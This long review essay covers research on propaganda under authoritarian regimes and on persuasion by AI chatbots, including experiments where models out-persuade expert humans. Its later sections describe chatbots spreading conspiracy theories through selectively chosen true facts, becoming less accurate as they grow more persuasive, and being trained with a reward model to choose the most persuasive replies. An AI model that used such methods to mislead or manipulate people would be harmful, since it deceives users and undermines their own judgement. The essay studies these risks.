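People become suspicious of a source when they catch it lying, and they catch some lies much more easily than others. A family that queues for bread knows the shops are short of it, whatever the newsreader announces, but has no independent knowledge of who started a war on another continent.

Wang and Hsu (2025), in *The enemy behind the scenes*, use this difference to explain why Chinese propaganda seems to work better on foreign affairs than on domestic ones. At home, citizens can compare the official account with their incomes and shop prices. Wang and Hsu cite the political scientist Haifeng Huang, who found that domestic propaganda in China sometimes lowers people's opinion of the government.

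Russia's invasion of Ukraine was harder to justify to the Chinese public than it might appear. In a 2012 poll, 48% of Chinese people viewed Russia favourably and almost 40% viewed it unfavourably, and Chinese schools and media had taught for decades that countries should respect each other's borders. State media blamed the war on the United States. Wang and Hsu surveyed people in two waves, starting at the very beginning of the war, and found that this message raised support for the invasion, especially among less nationalist citizens. The study was observational, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment, because people who follow state media may differ from others in ways the researchers didn't measure. It does suggest that people who are hard to fool about domestic matters, such as the price of pork, can still be easy to fool about a foreign war.

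Shirikov notes that Russian state media also failed to win the public over to measures against Covid, even though they blamed the West for the disease and celebrated Russia's vaccine as a national triumph.

A persuader who can choose the subject, whether a chatbot or a government ministry, will do better with matters that the audience can't check. Scepticism that people learned from false harvest figures may not help them much when the subject is a foreign election or an unfamiliar drug.

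### Obedience without belief

Some propaganda is so crude that its makers can hardly expect anyone to believe it. Huang has argued that it can still work as a display of strength. A government that puts the same absurd claim on every channel shows that it controls them all, and people who find the claim ridiculous may still decide not to protest because they think it would be hopeless.

This makes surveys in such countries hard to interpret. Someone who fears the police may tell a pollster that he supports the government, and a researcher will count him as persuaded. Alyukov writes in *Divided Nation* that television's portrait of an overwhelming pro-Putin majority leads some Russians to pretend to agree. Others change their minds to match what they think most people believe.

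Researchers use list experiments to distinguish sincere agreement from feigned agreement. They show half of the respondents a list of harmless statements, show the other half the same list plus a sensitive one such as "I support the president", and ask only how many statements each person agrees with, so nobody has to reveal an opinion on the sensitive statement. If people agree with an average of 1.9 statements on the shorter list and 2.5 on the longer one, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement. Alyukov cites such experiments as evidence that some of the shift towards the supposed majority is sincere.

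Alyukov also describes nearly 200 in-depth interviews with Russians from the first four months of the full-scale war. Very few people believed state media blindly, even among supporters of the invasion, and most agreed that the media manipulated the public. In a second set of interviews, with Russians who did not oppose the war, the politically engaged often acknowledged that pro-government sources were unreliable but kept relying on them because they found the independent media biased too. This reliance fits poorly with the immunity argument, which implies that people who distrust the media are hard to influence. Less engaged people tended to give up on political news.

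Alyukov argues that Russian propagandists benefit from showing their bias openly, because people who come to see all information as a weapon have no reason to prefer a careful report to a careless one and become readier to call any item false. Shirikov's 2020 quiz found little sign of such blanket distrust. Russians were about as ready as other people to call items false, as measured by c. The war may have changed that. People who tell an interviewer that all media lie may also still believe particular stories when they read them.

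### When a new source appears

Several studies have looked at what happened when a new television channel arrived, and they mostly found large effects. A new channel would make little difference to a population that had become immune to persuasion.

The clearest Russian case is from 1999, eight years after the end of the Soviet Union, when most voters had grown up with Soviet media. The private channel NTV, which reached only some parts of the country, campaigned against Unity, the party that backed Putin. An earlier study that Enikolopov and colleagues summarise found that access to NTV raised the combined vote share of the opposition by 6.3 percentage points and cut the pro-government party's share by 8.9 points. These effects were significantly larger than those in a similar American study. One proposed explanation is that an outlet has more influence where most others have been captured,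 because voters with few independent sources give each one more weight. This would make people living under propaganda easier for an independent outlet to persuade.

*Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) examined whether television from a hostile neighbour, Russia, influenced Ukrainian voters in the two national elections of 2014, held soon after Russia annexed Crimea. Analogue signals from Russia reached across the border, and hills and distance determined which Ukrainian settlements received them, so the study compared places with good reception with neighbouring places that had none. On average, Russian television substantially increased the vote for pro-Russian candidates, and survey data indicated that it had changed attitudes as well as turnout.

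The average effect masked differences between viewers. Russian television persuaded people who had previously supported pro-Russian candidates, while those with a negative view of Russia either did not move or turned further against it. Everyone could see the channels' bias, and many older viewers had also lived with Soviet television, but it was dislike of the source that predicted resistance.

Enikolopov and colleagues cite research by Maja Adena and others that found a similar reaction among Germans in the 1930s. Nazi antisemitic propaganda was effective in places with a history of antisemitism, but it reduced support for the Nazis' message where antisemitism had historically been low.

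Enikolopov and colleagues ran two experiments before Russia's 2016 parliamentary election, with TV Rain as the new source. In the first, they chose 15 of 42 midsize cities at random and offered everyone there a free month's subscription, advertising it on the social network VKontakte. On average, the offer had no significant effect on the vote for United Russia, the ruling party. The party's vote rose in districts that had favoured it in 2011 and fell slightly in those that had not.

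The second experiment gave subscription codes to a random part of a telephone sample of 1,211 people. Among those who got their news from social media, the offer again pushed people further in the direction they already leaned. Among those who relied on more traditional media, it reduced voting for the ruling party, whatever they had planned beforehand. By 2016 the Kremlin controlled all of the main television channels, so the people who moved against it were probably the ones who had been getting the most of its news.

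### Uncensored internet in Beijing

In the best experiment on censorship, *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) followed 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months. They gave a randomly chosen group free tools to bypass the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites such as those of the BBC and the *New York Times*.

Access alone had almost no effect. Nearly half of the students never used the tools, and hardly any of the others spent time on blocked news sites. But some students also received small incentives for four months to visit Western news outlets. After the incentives stopped, these students still spent an average of 435% more time on foreign news than before. When the free access ran out, about 23% of the newly exposed students paid to keep it.

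Because they read the foreign press, these students knew more about events that Chinese media had suppressed, trusted their government less, expected slower economic growth and were more likely to plan to leave China for graduate school. Access plus encouragement moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th when Chen and Yang ranked all the students on these outcomes combined. The students had already known that their news was censored, but they had not managed to correct for what was missing.

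Few of the effects spread from one student to another. When a student followed foreign news and learned of a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculate that this is too little to inform the whole student population unless a campaign encouraged everyone to read foreign news.

The students in the experiment did not look for a new source on their own, and a government can rely on that. But once they had read one for a few months, they trusted it more and changed their views. Their views had been stable mostly because of habit and low curiosity, which would offer little protection against a persuader that approached them.

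The students responded to newspapers that contained a good deal of accurate information. That is a good thing, but it means the experiment can't show how they would have responded to skilled lies. It does show that life under censorship had not closed their minds to everything.

### Arguments from relatives

Russians with family in Ukraine heard about the war from people living through it. In April 2022, seven weeks after the invasion began, three social scientists surveyed 1,880 Ukrainians about these conversations. Good Authority's *Is Russia’s wartime propaganda more powerful than family bonds?* reports that 48% of respondents had at least one relative in Russia, and 59% of that group had discussed the war with their relatives there.

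The Ukrainians rated how strongly their relatives had believed Russian war propaganda at first, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the median rating was 8. When they judged the effect of their own arguments, 54% saw none, 22% thought their relative now believed the propaganda a little less, 16% thought the relative believed it a lot less, and 8% thought they had made matters worse.

Weakening a relative's belief in 38% of cases is a fairly good result when state television promotes the opposite view, so this does not prove that Russians resist even the best evidence. Most of the relatives were aunts, uncles and cousins, and more than half of the conversations about the war had stopped by the time of the survey. Among the 228 Ukrainians who were still talking to their relatives, 59% said their relatives' belief had weakened to some degree and only 4% said it had strengthened.

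Longer contact may have made the difference, but it is just as likely that people stopped calling the relatives who wouldn't listen. The survey had no control group, and it recorded only what Ukrainians believed their relatives thought. A cousin who says "perhaps you're right" may just want to end the quarrel. The survey is also weak evidence of what a better persuader could do, since most of the Ukrainians were amateurs, under bombardment and understandably angry.

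### Distrust of one source, trust in another

People who distrust one broadcaster still have to get their information elsewhere. Putin's critics were good at spotting pro-Kremlin falsehoods, but Shirikov's thesis reports that they accepted roughly 40–45% of false stories that suited their own views. They had become wary of the government, but a forger who shared their politics would have found them about as easy to fool as Putin's supporters were.

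People also tend to think that others are more at risk than they are. According to Kazun's *"Fake News" Is What Happens to Others*, Russian television viewers think internet users are more likely to be victims of fake news, and internet users think the reverse. At least one group must be wrong, and neither seems to feel much need for caution about its own sources.

But distrust of official news doesn't automatically lead people to trust a rival source. Among Putin's supporters who considered Channel One truthful, 5.4% trusted at least one independent outlet, compared with 6.6% of those who thought it often published falsehoods. This small difference counts against the pessimistic idea that people who give up on official news will trust the next source that sounds independent. The Beijing students came to trust foreign newspapers only after months of reading them.

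These results suggest that people's response to an AI persuader would depend heavily on whose side they thought it was on. Putin's supporters would probably treat a chatbot they saw as Western much as they treat independent media, rejecting its true statements along with its false ones. They would be much less resistant to a chatbot they saw as neutral or Russian. Their years of exposure to state television would help them resist a chatbot only if it resembled state television in some way that put them off.

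Evidence from other formerly communist countries is thinner, and most of it concerns Russian influence. A London School of Economics (LSE) report cites a survey in which about 40% of Ukrainians believed conspiracy theories about the West, such as the claim that the United States was building secret bioweapons in Ukraine. *Language and Political Attitudes in the Russian World* (2023) concluded that internet news, Russian social media and the messaging service Telegram had played an important part in shaping its Russian-speaking respondents' opinions since the war in Ukraine escalated in February 2022. In an experiment, AI persuaders also shifted the views of Polish voters. None of these populations looks immune, but these results don't show whether their communist past made them easier or harder to persuade.

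Age is a rough proxy for length of exposure to propaganda, because Russians over 55 in 2020 had spent at least their first 25 years under Soviet rule. In Shirikov's quizzes, they were more likely than younger people to call a story false, whether or not it was. He suggests that communist propaganda may have taught them to be wary. But the pattern did not appear in his separate online survey, or in the quiz results for the headlines used in both the quizzes and the survey, so this modest wariness seems to depend on the story.

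## Persuasion by AI through the volume of information

Chatbots can put far more information into a conversation than a human can type, and this seems to explain most of their advantage in persuasion. Someone who changes her mind after reading thirty true and relevant facts has responded to ordinary persuasion. That is less clear if a third of the facts are false, or if they arrive too quickly for her to examine them.

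The main experiments, all in democracies, measure how far ordinary people move when a chatbot argues with them for ten or fifteen minutes.

### Against human experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the four experiments that Clark summarised. The first three measured opinions. Participants recruited online rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a human or an AI persuader, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political, so the results exclude any effect of simply chatting with a machine.

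The researchers recruited skilled human opponents as well as 132 ordinary online workers. They held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people competed to change strangers' minds, and hired 87 of the best. They also recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the proposals by vote, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research each. Another 19 opponents were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations meant to persuade people. The top performers in every group except the ordinary workers could win up to £1,000.

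| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems shifted opinion by about 13 points in every comparison. None of the 275 laypeople, tournament winners and debaters matched the AI average. The best of them shifted opinion by an estimated 9.9 points, after special coaching. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. Some of these opponents would have given a different answer after any conversation, so these shares are not persuasion rates.

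This is superhuman persuasion at one task, a short text conversation between strangers. The task favoured the AI because debaters and canvassers mostly persuade people by speaking, and here they had to type every message from scratch. The researchers had disabled pasting to keep out AI-written text. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that salespeople, negotiators, politicians, or people the audience already knows and trusts might do better.

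In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK. The firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated gave more on average.

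Giving away pennies from an unexpected pound is a small sacrifice that most people would probably not regret. But the result rules out one comforting explanation of the other three experiments, that people only moved a slider and would not have acted on their new opinions.

### From longer replies to changed minds

In the first experiment, debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each. The AI systems produced 294 words in under a second. Over a conversation, the AI systems wrote roughly 1,900 words, while even debaters coached to compete with them wrote fewer than 300.

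Longer replies can include more factual claims. Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. "This would save the health service £40 million a year" counts as a claim, but "it's the decent thing to do" does not. The AI systems averaged about 37 claims per conversation.

To try to close the gap with the AI, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The debaters then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

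The researchers then limited the AI's replies to about the length of a debater's and made it wait about 92 seconds before each one. Its claims fell from 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of exchanges stayed the same, so shorter conversations can't explain the drop.

Participants' ratings fit this account. The slowed AI's ratings fell most for the strength of its arguments and how much people felt they had learned, by about 12 points each. Ratings for how well people felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell only about half as much, and people found the slowed AI more human. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for claim density, the researchers could not detect any further advantage for AI.

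The relationship is roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of claims adds about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 is 1.6 doublings, and the AI lost 4.2 points when the researchers reversed that increase. Each doubling was therefore worth about

4.2 / log₂(37/12) ≈ 4.2 / 1.62 ≈ 2.6 points

This is a rough figure, because the researchers changed the length and speed of the replies along with the number of claims. One of their results also fits the account badly. Coaching gave the debaters 1.6 extra claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies they ended up with fewer than five. The slowed AI needed about 12 to do equally well. Either the debaters' claims were better chosen, or they were doing something useful that a count of claims doesn't measure.

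Making more claims could be more persuasive for several reasons. Each claim may add a little to the case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Both are ordinary persuasion. But people may also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims themselves, and a persuader could exploit that habit by padding the list. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

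The results on accuracy make the last possibility harder to dismiss. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasion, compared with 89% for the number of all claims. Participants also seemed almost unable to tell when a persuader was making false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants felt as well informed by false claims as by true ones.

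Readers of news headlines do better than this, even in Russia, where Shirikov's quiz takers believed true stories noticeably more often than false ones. But they could consider one headline at a time, while someone who reads 37 claims in 14 minutes has about 23 seconds for each and must also write replies in that time.

### What makes a model more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a larger study from 2025, had already linked AI's persuasiveness to the information it provides. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to 19 language models about 707 political issues, and varied the models, their training and their instructions.

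Bigger models were slightly more persuasive. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Differences in post-training, the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently equal in size, differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also trained models to persuade. In their most successful method, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind the most. This raised the effect of two open models by 2.3 points, from a base of 7.3, and made the smaller one at least as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with modest resources could therefore build a strong persuader without any AI company's cooperation.

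The method is a simple form of the optimised attack described earlier, so it might have found hidden quirks in human judgement. It seems mostly to have selected for information, since the replies it chose contained more factual claims. But it was unlikely to find anything very strange, because it could only choose among replies that an ordinary model had written.

Models were also more persuasive when told to use facts and evidence, shifting opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told simply to be as persuasive as they could. Some well-known psychological tactics did worse than the simple instruction. These included moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judgement and invites people to reflect on their own experience. In the 2026 experiments, human persuaders who said they had relied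 on stories, values or careful listening did no better than those who had relied on facts. These results reflect how well people and current models use the tactics, and it may be possible to use them considerably better.

Personal data made AI messages only slightly more persuasive, though since the Cambridge Analytica scandal many people have feared messages tailored to each voter's psychology. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information such as a person's initial opinion, the reasons for it, age, gender and party, and used it to train some of them. This increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and by no more than one point with any method.

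One reason may be that a chatbot already adapts to whatever the other person writes. GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive in conversation than through a single 200-word message, without being given any personal data. A short questionnaire also provides little information for tailoring, and a chatbot with months of someone's private messages would have much more.

The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who were initially opposed. That combination produced 22.5 claims per conversation, about four times the study average, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% across the study.

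### Conflicting results on information

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for opposing candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They measured the effect as the gap in candidate preference, on a 100-point scale, between people who had talked to one side's chatbot and people who had talked to the other's. When they told the chatbots not to use facts or evidence, the gap fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. The chatbot told to support Karol Nawrocki without facts moved his own supporters about three points towards his opponent. In a separate comparison in Poland, leaving out personalisation made no detectable difference.

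Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, doubt that such results prove that information is what persuades, because a ban on facts may just make a model worse at conversation. They ran two experiments with 19,145 people, on the minimum wage and on college tuition rates for illegal immigrants, using the 2025 study's instruction to use information. Overall, the instruction did not make the models more persuasive. It increased the effect of Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, but nearly halved that of GPT-5, from 20.4 points to 11.0. These points measure differences in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, so they are not comparable with shifts in average agreement.

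Chen and colleagues also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. The prominence of named sources and numbers had almost no relationship with how much people changed their views. Calls to action, such as a suggestion to phone a state representative, had the strongest relationship, while challenging the person's views was associated with less persuasion. The causation could easily run the other way. A chatbot may suggest a phone call because the person already agrees, and argue harder with someone who is resisting.

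The fall in GPT-5's effect is stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random. It shows that telling a model to cite more evidence can make it less persuasive, perhaps because the result reads like a briefing paper. This is compatible with the experiment with the slowed AI, which concerned how much a persuader can write rather than how heavily it relies on sources. The volume of material seems to matter, but hard facts may be only one kind of material that persuades.

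The same study compared chatbots with real campaign advertising. On immigration, conversations with a chatbot raised support by 20.3 points, while a 30-to-60-second campaign video raised it by 13.5. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the chatbots typically had seven turns and wrote more than 600 words. It is still informative about campaigns, because they can't easily make a voter watch ten minutes of advertising.

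*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), an earlier review, seems to contradict all of this. It combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no average difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. The estimate was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the models (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09).

Most of the disagreement probably comes from what those studies tested. The review covered research available up to May 2025, on models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. Seven of its 12 estimates came from single written messages, several of them under 200 words. Being able to write 300 words in a second gives a machine little advantage when both sides submit one short text. The results also varied widely between studies, so the near-zero average doesn't describe any particular kind of contest well.

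Even the newer experiments lag behind the technology. Hackenburg and colleagues finished collecting their data on human experts in May 2026, with models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and companies have since released stronger ones. Much of the other evidence comes from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. These results are better read as a lower bound on how persuasive AI can be than as an upper bound, though they don't establish how much further a more capable system could go.

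### Arguing for falsehoods

If persuasion depends on facts, the truth should have an advantage, because more good facts support it. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,724 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o then argued for or against it.

The ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when it argued against, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A version with its safeguards removed did about the same. One participant went from 49% to 99% confidence that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Increases this large were rare, and very large decreases were more common. But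 on average, participants rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them, and trusted AI more afterwards.

The model could promote conspiracies without lying much. When the researchers told it to use only accurate information, its ability to promote them fell to 4.8 points, while its ability to refute them hardly changed. It failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was meant to, often because it began with the case for the theory and then argued against it as it set out the facts. When it did comply, it misled people with true statements that it had selected or stripped of context. The evening news in the earlier example deceives its viewers the same way, and a fact-checker who examined each statement separately would miss the deception.

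In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to fabricate information made it slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. This suggests that false claims are mostly a by-product of searching for more claims to make. David Rand, a senior author of that study and of the election study, suspects that a chatbot pushed for more facts eventually runs out of accurate ones and starts inventing them (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

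Costello and colleagues also found that the false beliefs were easy to correct. After a second conversation, in which an AI identified and rebutted the false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start. But they had first learned that the earlier chatbot had misled them, and the correction came immediately. Outside a laboratory, people may never learn that they were misled or get a prompt correction. The participants were also initially undecided, so the results provide little evidence about people with firm convictions.

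### Poland, Canada and the United States

Poland is the only formerly communist country in these experiments, and its results are a poor test of whether a history of propaganda protects people. In the election study, the gap between opposing chatbots was 9.9 points in Poland, 10.0 in Canada and 2.9 in the United States. Canada has no communist history and its voters moved just as far as Poland's, so the larger gap in Poland than in the United States is not evidence that communism left Poles more persuadable.

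A better explanation is that Americans had already made up their minds about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. A statistical model based mainly on people's earlier preferences accounted for 94% of the variation in Americans' preferences after the conversation. Similar models accounted for about 79% in Canada and Poland. The conversations also differed. Half of the American ones were about the candidates' personalities, which persuaded people less than policy did, but even the policy conversations produced a gap of only about four points.

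Americans were easier to persuade on a less familiar subject. Lin and colleagues also had chatbots argue for and against a Massachusetts ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among voters without strong views on the proposal, the gap between the two sides was 22.7 points. Topic therefore made a larger difference within the United States than nationality made across the three countries.

AI persuasion had nearly the same effect in Poland and Canada, which is some evidence against strong immunity from a country's experience of propaganda. If that experience cut the effect by three-quarters, for example, the Polish result should have been far below the Canadian one unless something else made up the difference. A smaller benefit could easily go undetected, because sampling error means the true Polish effect could be about four points above or below the Canadian one. The candidates, the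 issues and some of the AI models also differed between the two countries, and many Polish participants were too young to remember communism.

Age offers a slightly better comparison, because older Poles grew up under communism and younger ones did not. In an exploratory analysis, Lin and colleagues found that the chatbots had less effect on older Poles. This fits the prediction of learned immunity, and older Russians were also warier in some of Shirikov's quizzes. But older people may also have firmer political loyalties or less experience with chatbots, and the researchers did not ask about exposure to propaganda. A fairer test would compare age groups in Poland and Canada on the same issue. If life under communism taught people to resist, the difference between old and young should be larger in Poland.

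It is also unclear whether the voters knew the AI would try to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025) reports that they did, but according to Lin and colleagues, the researchers in the American experiment presented the AI as neutral and non-judgemental, and explained its instructions to persuade only afterwards. People who expect manipulation might have reacted differently, since warnings can roughly halve the effect of an AI persuader.

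### How long the effects last

In the 2025 British study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect in the American election experiment remained after the same period. It puts the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, so the chatbots' remaining effect was about as large as advertising's initial effect.

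The longest follow-up comes from the contest with human experts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments again, a median of ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversations, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

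Most of the loss seems to happen early. If people had kept losing 60% of the remaining effect every month, nothing measurable would have been left after ten months. A small part of the change lasts much longer than the rest. Politeness or inattention can't easily explain that part, because few people would remember after ten months which answer would have pleased the researchers.

The follow-up also provides weak evidence that the AI did not persuade people simply by overwhelming them with text before they could object. Psychologists have found that opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster, but the AI retained at least as large a share of its initial effect as slower human persuaders did. The evidence is weak because so little of the human effect was left to compare.

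A persuader who wants to change opinions lastingly, and not just win a vote next week, would probably have to talk to people more than once. These experiments did not test whether repeated conversations with the same chatbot would sustain the effect or whether people would tire of it.

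## Messages that exploit cognitive weaknesses

In the political experiments, chatbots shifted people's views mostly by giving them arguments, true or false. Other attacks use bad reasons or none. Some still depend on the target understanding the message, as when a shopping assistant with a hidden goal talks to a customer, but a flashing light can trigger a seizure in a viewer who has understood nothing. In experiments, attacks that don't depend on meaning have mostly had small effects, on choices that people hardly cared about, even though scepticism is little help against them.

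### Flashing lights and hidden words

On 16 December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* on Japanese television showed a few seconds of red and blue light alternating about 12 times a second. Ambulances took nearly 700 viewers, mostly children, to hospital, some of them with epileptic seizures. The children didn't have to believe anything or follow the plot to be affected, and distrusting television wouldn't have protected them.

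A picture can therefore affect the brain regardless of its meaning. But a seizure isn't persuasion, and only about one person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy. Thousands more children reported milder symptoms, many of them after the news had spread. Some researchers suspect that anxiety caused a large share of these symptoms, which would mean that many of the children felt ill because of what they had heard about the broadcast.

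Laboratory experiments have found that subliminal advertising can have modest effects under favourable conditions. For example, people who are already thirsty are somewhat more likely to choose a drink immediately after its brand name is shown to them subliminally. Earlier, in 1957, the American market researcher James Vicary had announced that sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola jumped after he flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen too briefly for anyone to notice. He later admitted that it was a gimmick and that he had too little data to show anything.

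Priming is the effect of one word or image on a person's response to the next. For example, people reliably recognise the word "nurse" faster after reading "doctor". Some researchers claimed that priming could also change behaviour. In a famous 1996 experiment, students walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences containing words associated with old age. When another team repeated the experiment with infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch, the slowdown disappeared. Several other striking priming results have also failed to replicate, so such results are a poor reason to fear hidden control of behaviour.

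### Images designed to fool machines

The best evidence for a perceptual attack comes from computer vision. Someone who knows how an object-recognition program works can calculate a slight change to many pixels that makes the program mistake an elephant for a clock, although a person still sees an elephant. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial image. They usually cap the change to each pixel at a fixed amount on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

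Nobody can do this calculation for a human brain, because nobody has a full description of its connections. But an image that fools several programs often fools another as well. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether such images also fool people. They added to each of ten programs a layer that blurred images roughly as the eye does, altered photographs to fool all ten at once, and showed the photographs to 38 people.

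Each photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and the viewer pressed a button to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". In one condition neither label was right. When shown an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog", for example, people chose "dog" more often than chance. In another condition one label was right, and people made more mistakes with the altered photographs than with controls. The controls carried the same alteration turned upside down, which degraded the picture about as much without suggesting a particular animal.

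*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the increase in mistakes was 4–9 percentage points, a medium-sized effect (Cohen's d = 0.66). The numbers of participants exactly match those from 2018, so this appears to be a new analysis of the same experiment, not a replication.

In 2018, people with unlimited time generally identified the photographs correctly, and the bias towards a wrong answer was significant only when people responded quickly. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran three new experiments, each with about 390 people, in which the pictures stayed on the screen until the viewer answered. In two of them, people saw two almost identical copies of a photograph and had to say which looked more like something it didn't show, such as a cat. One copy was altered towards "cat", and people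 chose it 5–7 percentage points more often than chance. In the third experiment, where the photograph did show the object, the bias was 3–5 points. Some alterations changed no pixel by more than 2 brightness levels out of 255, and larger alterations had larger effects.

These people had no good reason to prefer either picture, so the alteration broke a tie. Someone free to answer "neither" would presumably have done so. Researchers also dispute how much human and machine errors overlap. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* re-examined an earlier study of much stranger images, such as an orange curve that a program had labelled "volcano", and tested whether people still agreed with the program when the other options also resembled the curve. Veerabadran and colleagues report that critics consider the agreement weak and dependent on which images and answers the researcher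 offers.

Elsayed and colleagues speculated that someone could affect an election by altering a politician's photograph to make the face look untrustworthy. Neither they nor Veerabadran and colleagues tested this on faces or votes. A picture editor can already choose an unflattering photograph, which would probably have a larger effect. A bias of a few points could be worth money to a website that wants idle visitors to click on one picture rather than another, but it is very unlikely to change the mind of someone who already has an opinion of the politician.

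### An adversary trained on human choices

An image that fools machines affects people only by luck, insofar as human and machine vision happen to be alike. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, aimed at people directly. They built an automatic search for weaknesses in human choice, in four steps:

1. They recorded the choices of people playing a simple game in the ordinary way.
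2. They fitted a model to the records, a small neural network that predicted a player's next choice from earlier choices and rewards.
3. They let a second program, the adversary, practise against the model, and rewarded it whenever the model did what they wanted.
4. They put the trained adversary in charge of the game for new people.

The model matters because this kind of training takes hundreds of thousands of steps, and real people are too slow and expensive to practise on.

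In the first game, players chose between two squares 100 times and earned one cent whenever a smiling face appeared. The adversary decided before each turn which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't just make one square better. In the second game, players pressed a key when they saw a common symbol and held back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols. In the third game, players decided in each of ten rounds how much of a sum to hand to the adversary. The experimenters tripled what they handed over, and the adversary decided how much to give back.

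| Game | People whose choices trained the model | New people tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | Players chose the adversary's square 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they had no preference |
| Common and rare symbols | 770 | 139 | 11.7 mistakes, compared with 9.5 when the order was random |
| Trust, selfish adversary | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random |
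| Trust, fair adversary | 232 | 155 | Earnings were significantly more equal than with a partner that repaid at random |

The adversary succeeded in all the games, but the size of its effect varied widely. A shift from 50% to 70% is large. In the second game, the adversary caused 2.2 extra mistakes over 350 turns, which is fewer than one per 100 turns.

In simulations of the first game, the adversary rewarded choices of its own square early, until the player settled there. It then assigned the other square's rewards to turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square and so wouldn't see them. One simulated player tended to switch back after an unrewarded try, so the adversary placed those rewards on exactly the turns when the player had just left the other square. In the trust game, the selfish adversary repaid generously at first and then cut its repayments sharply.

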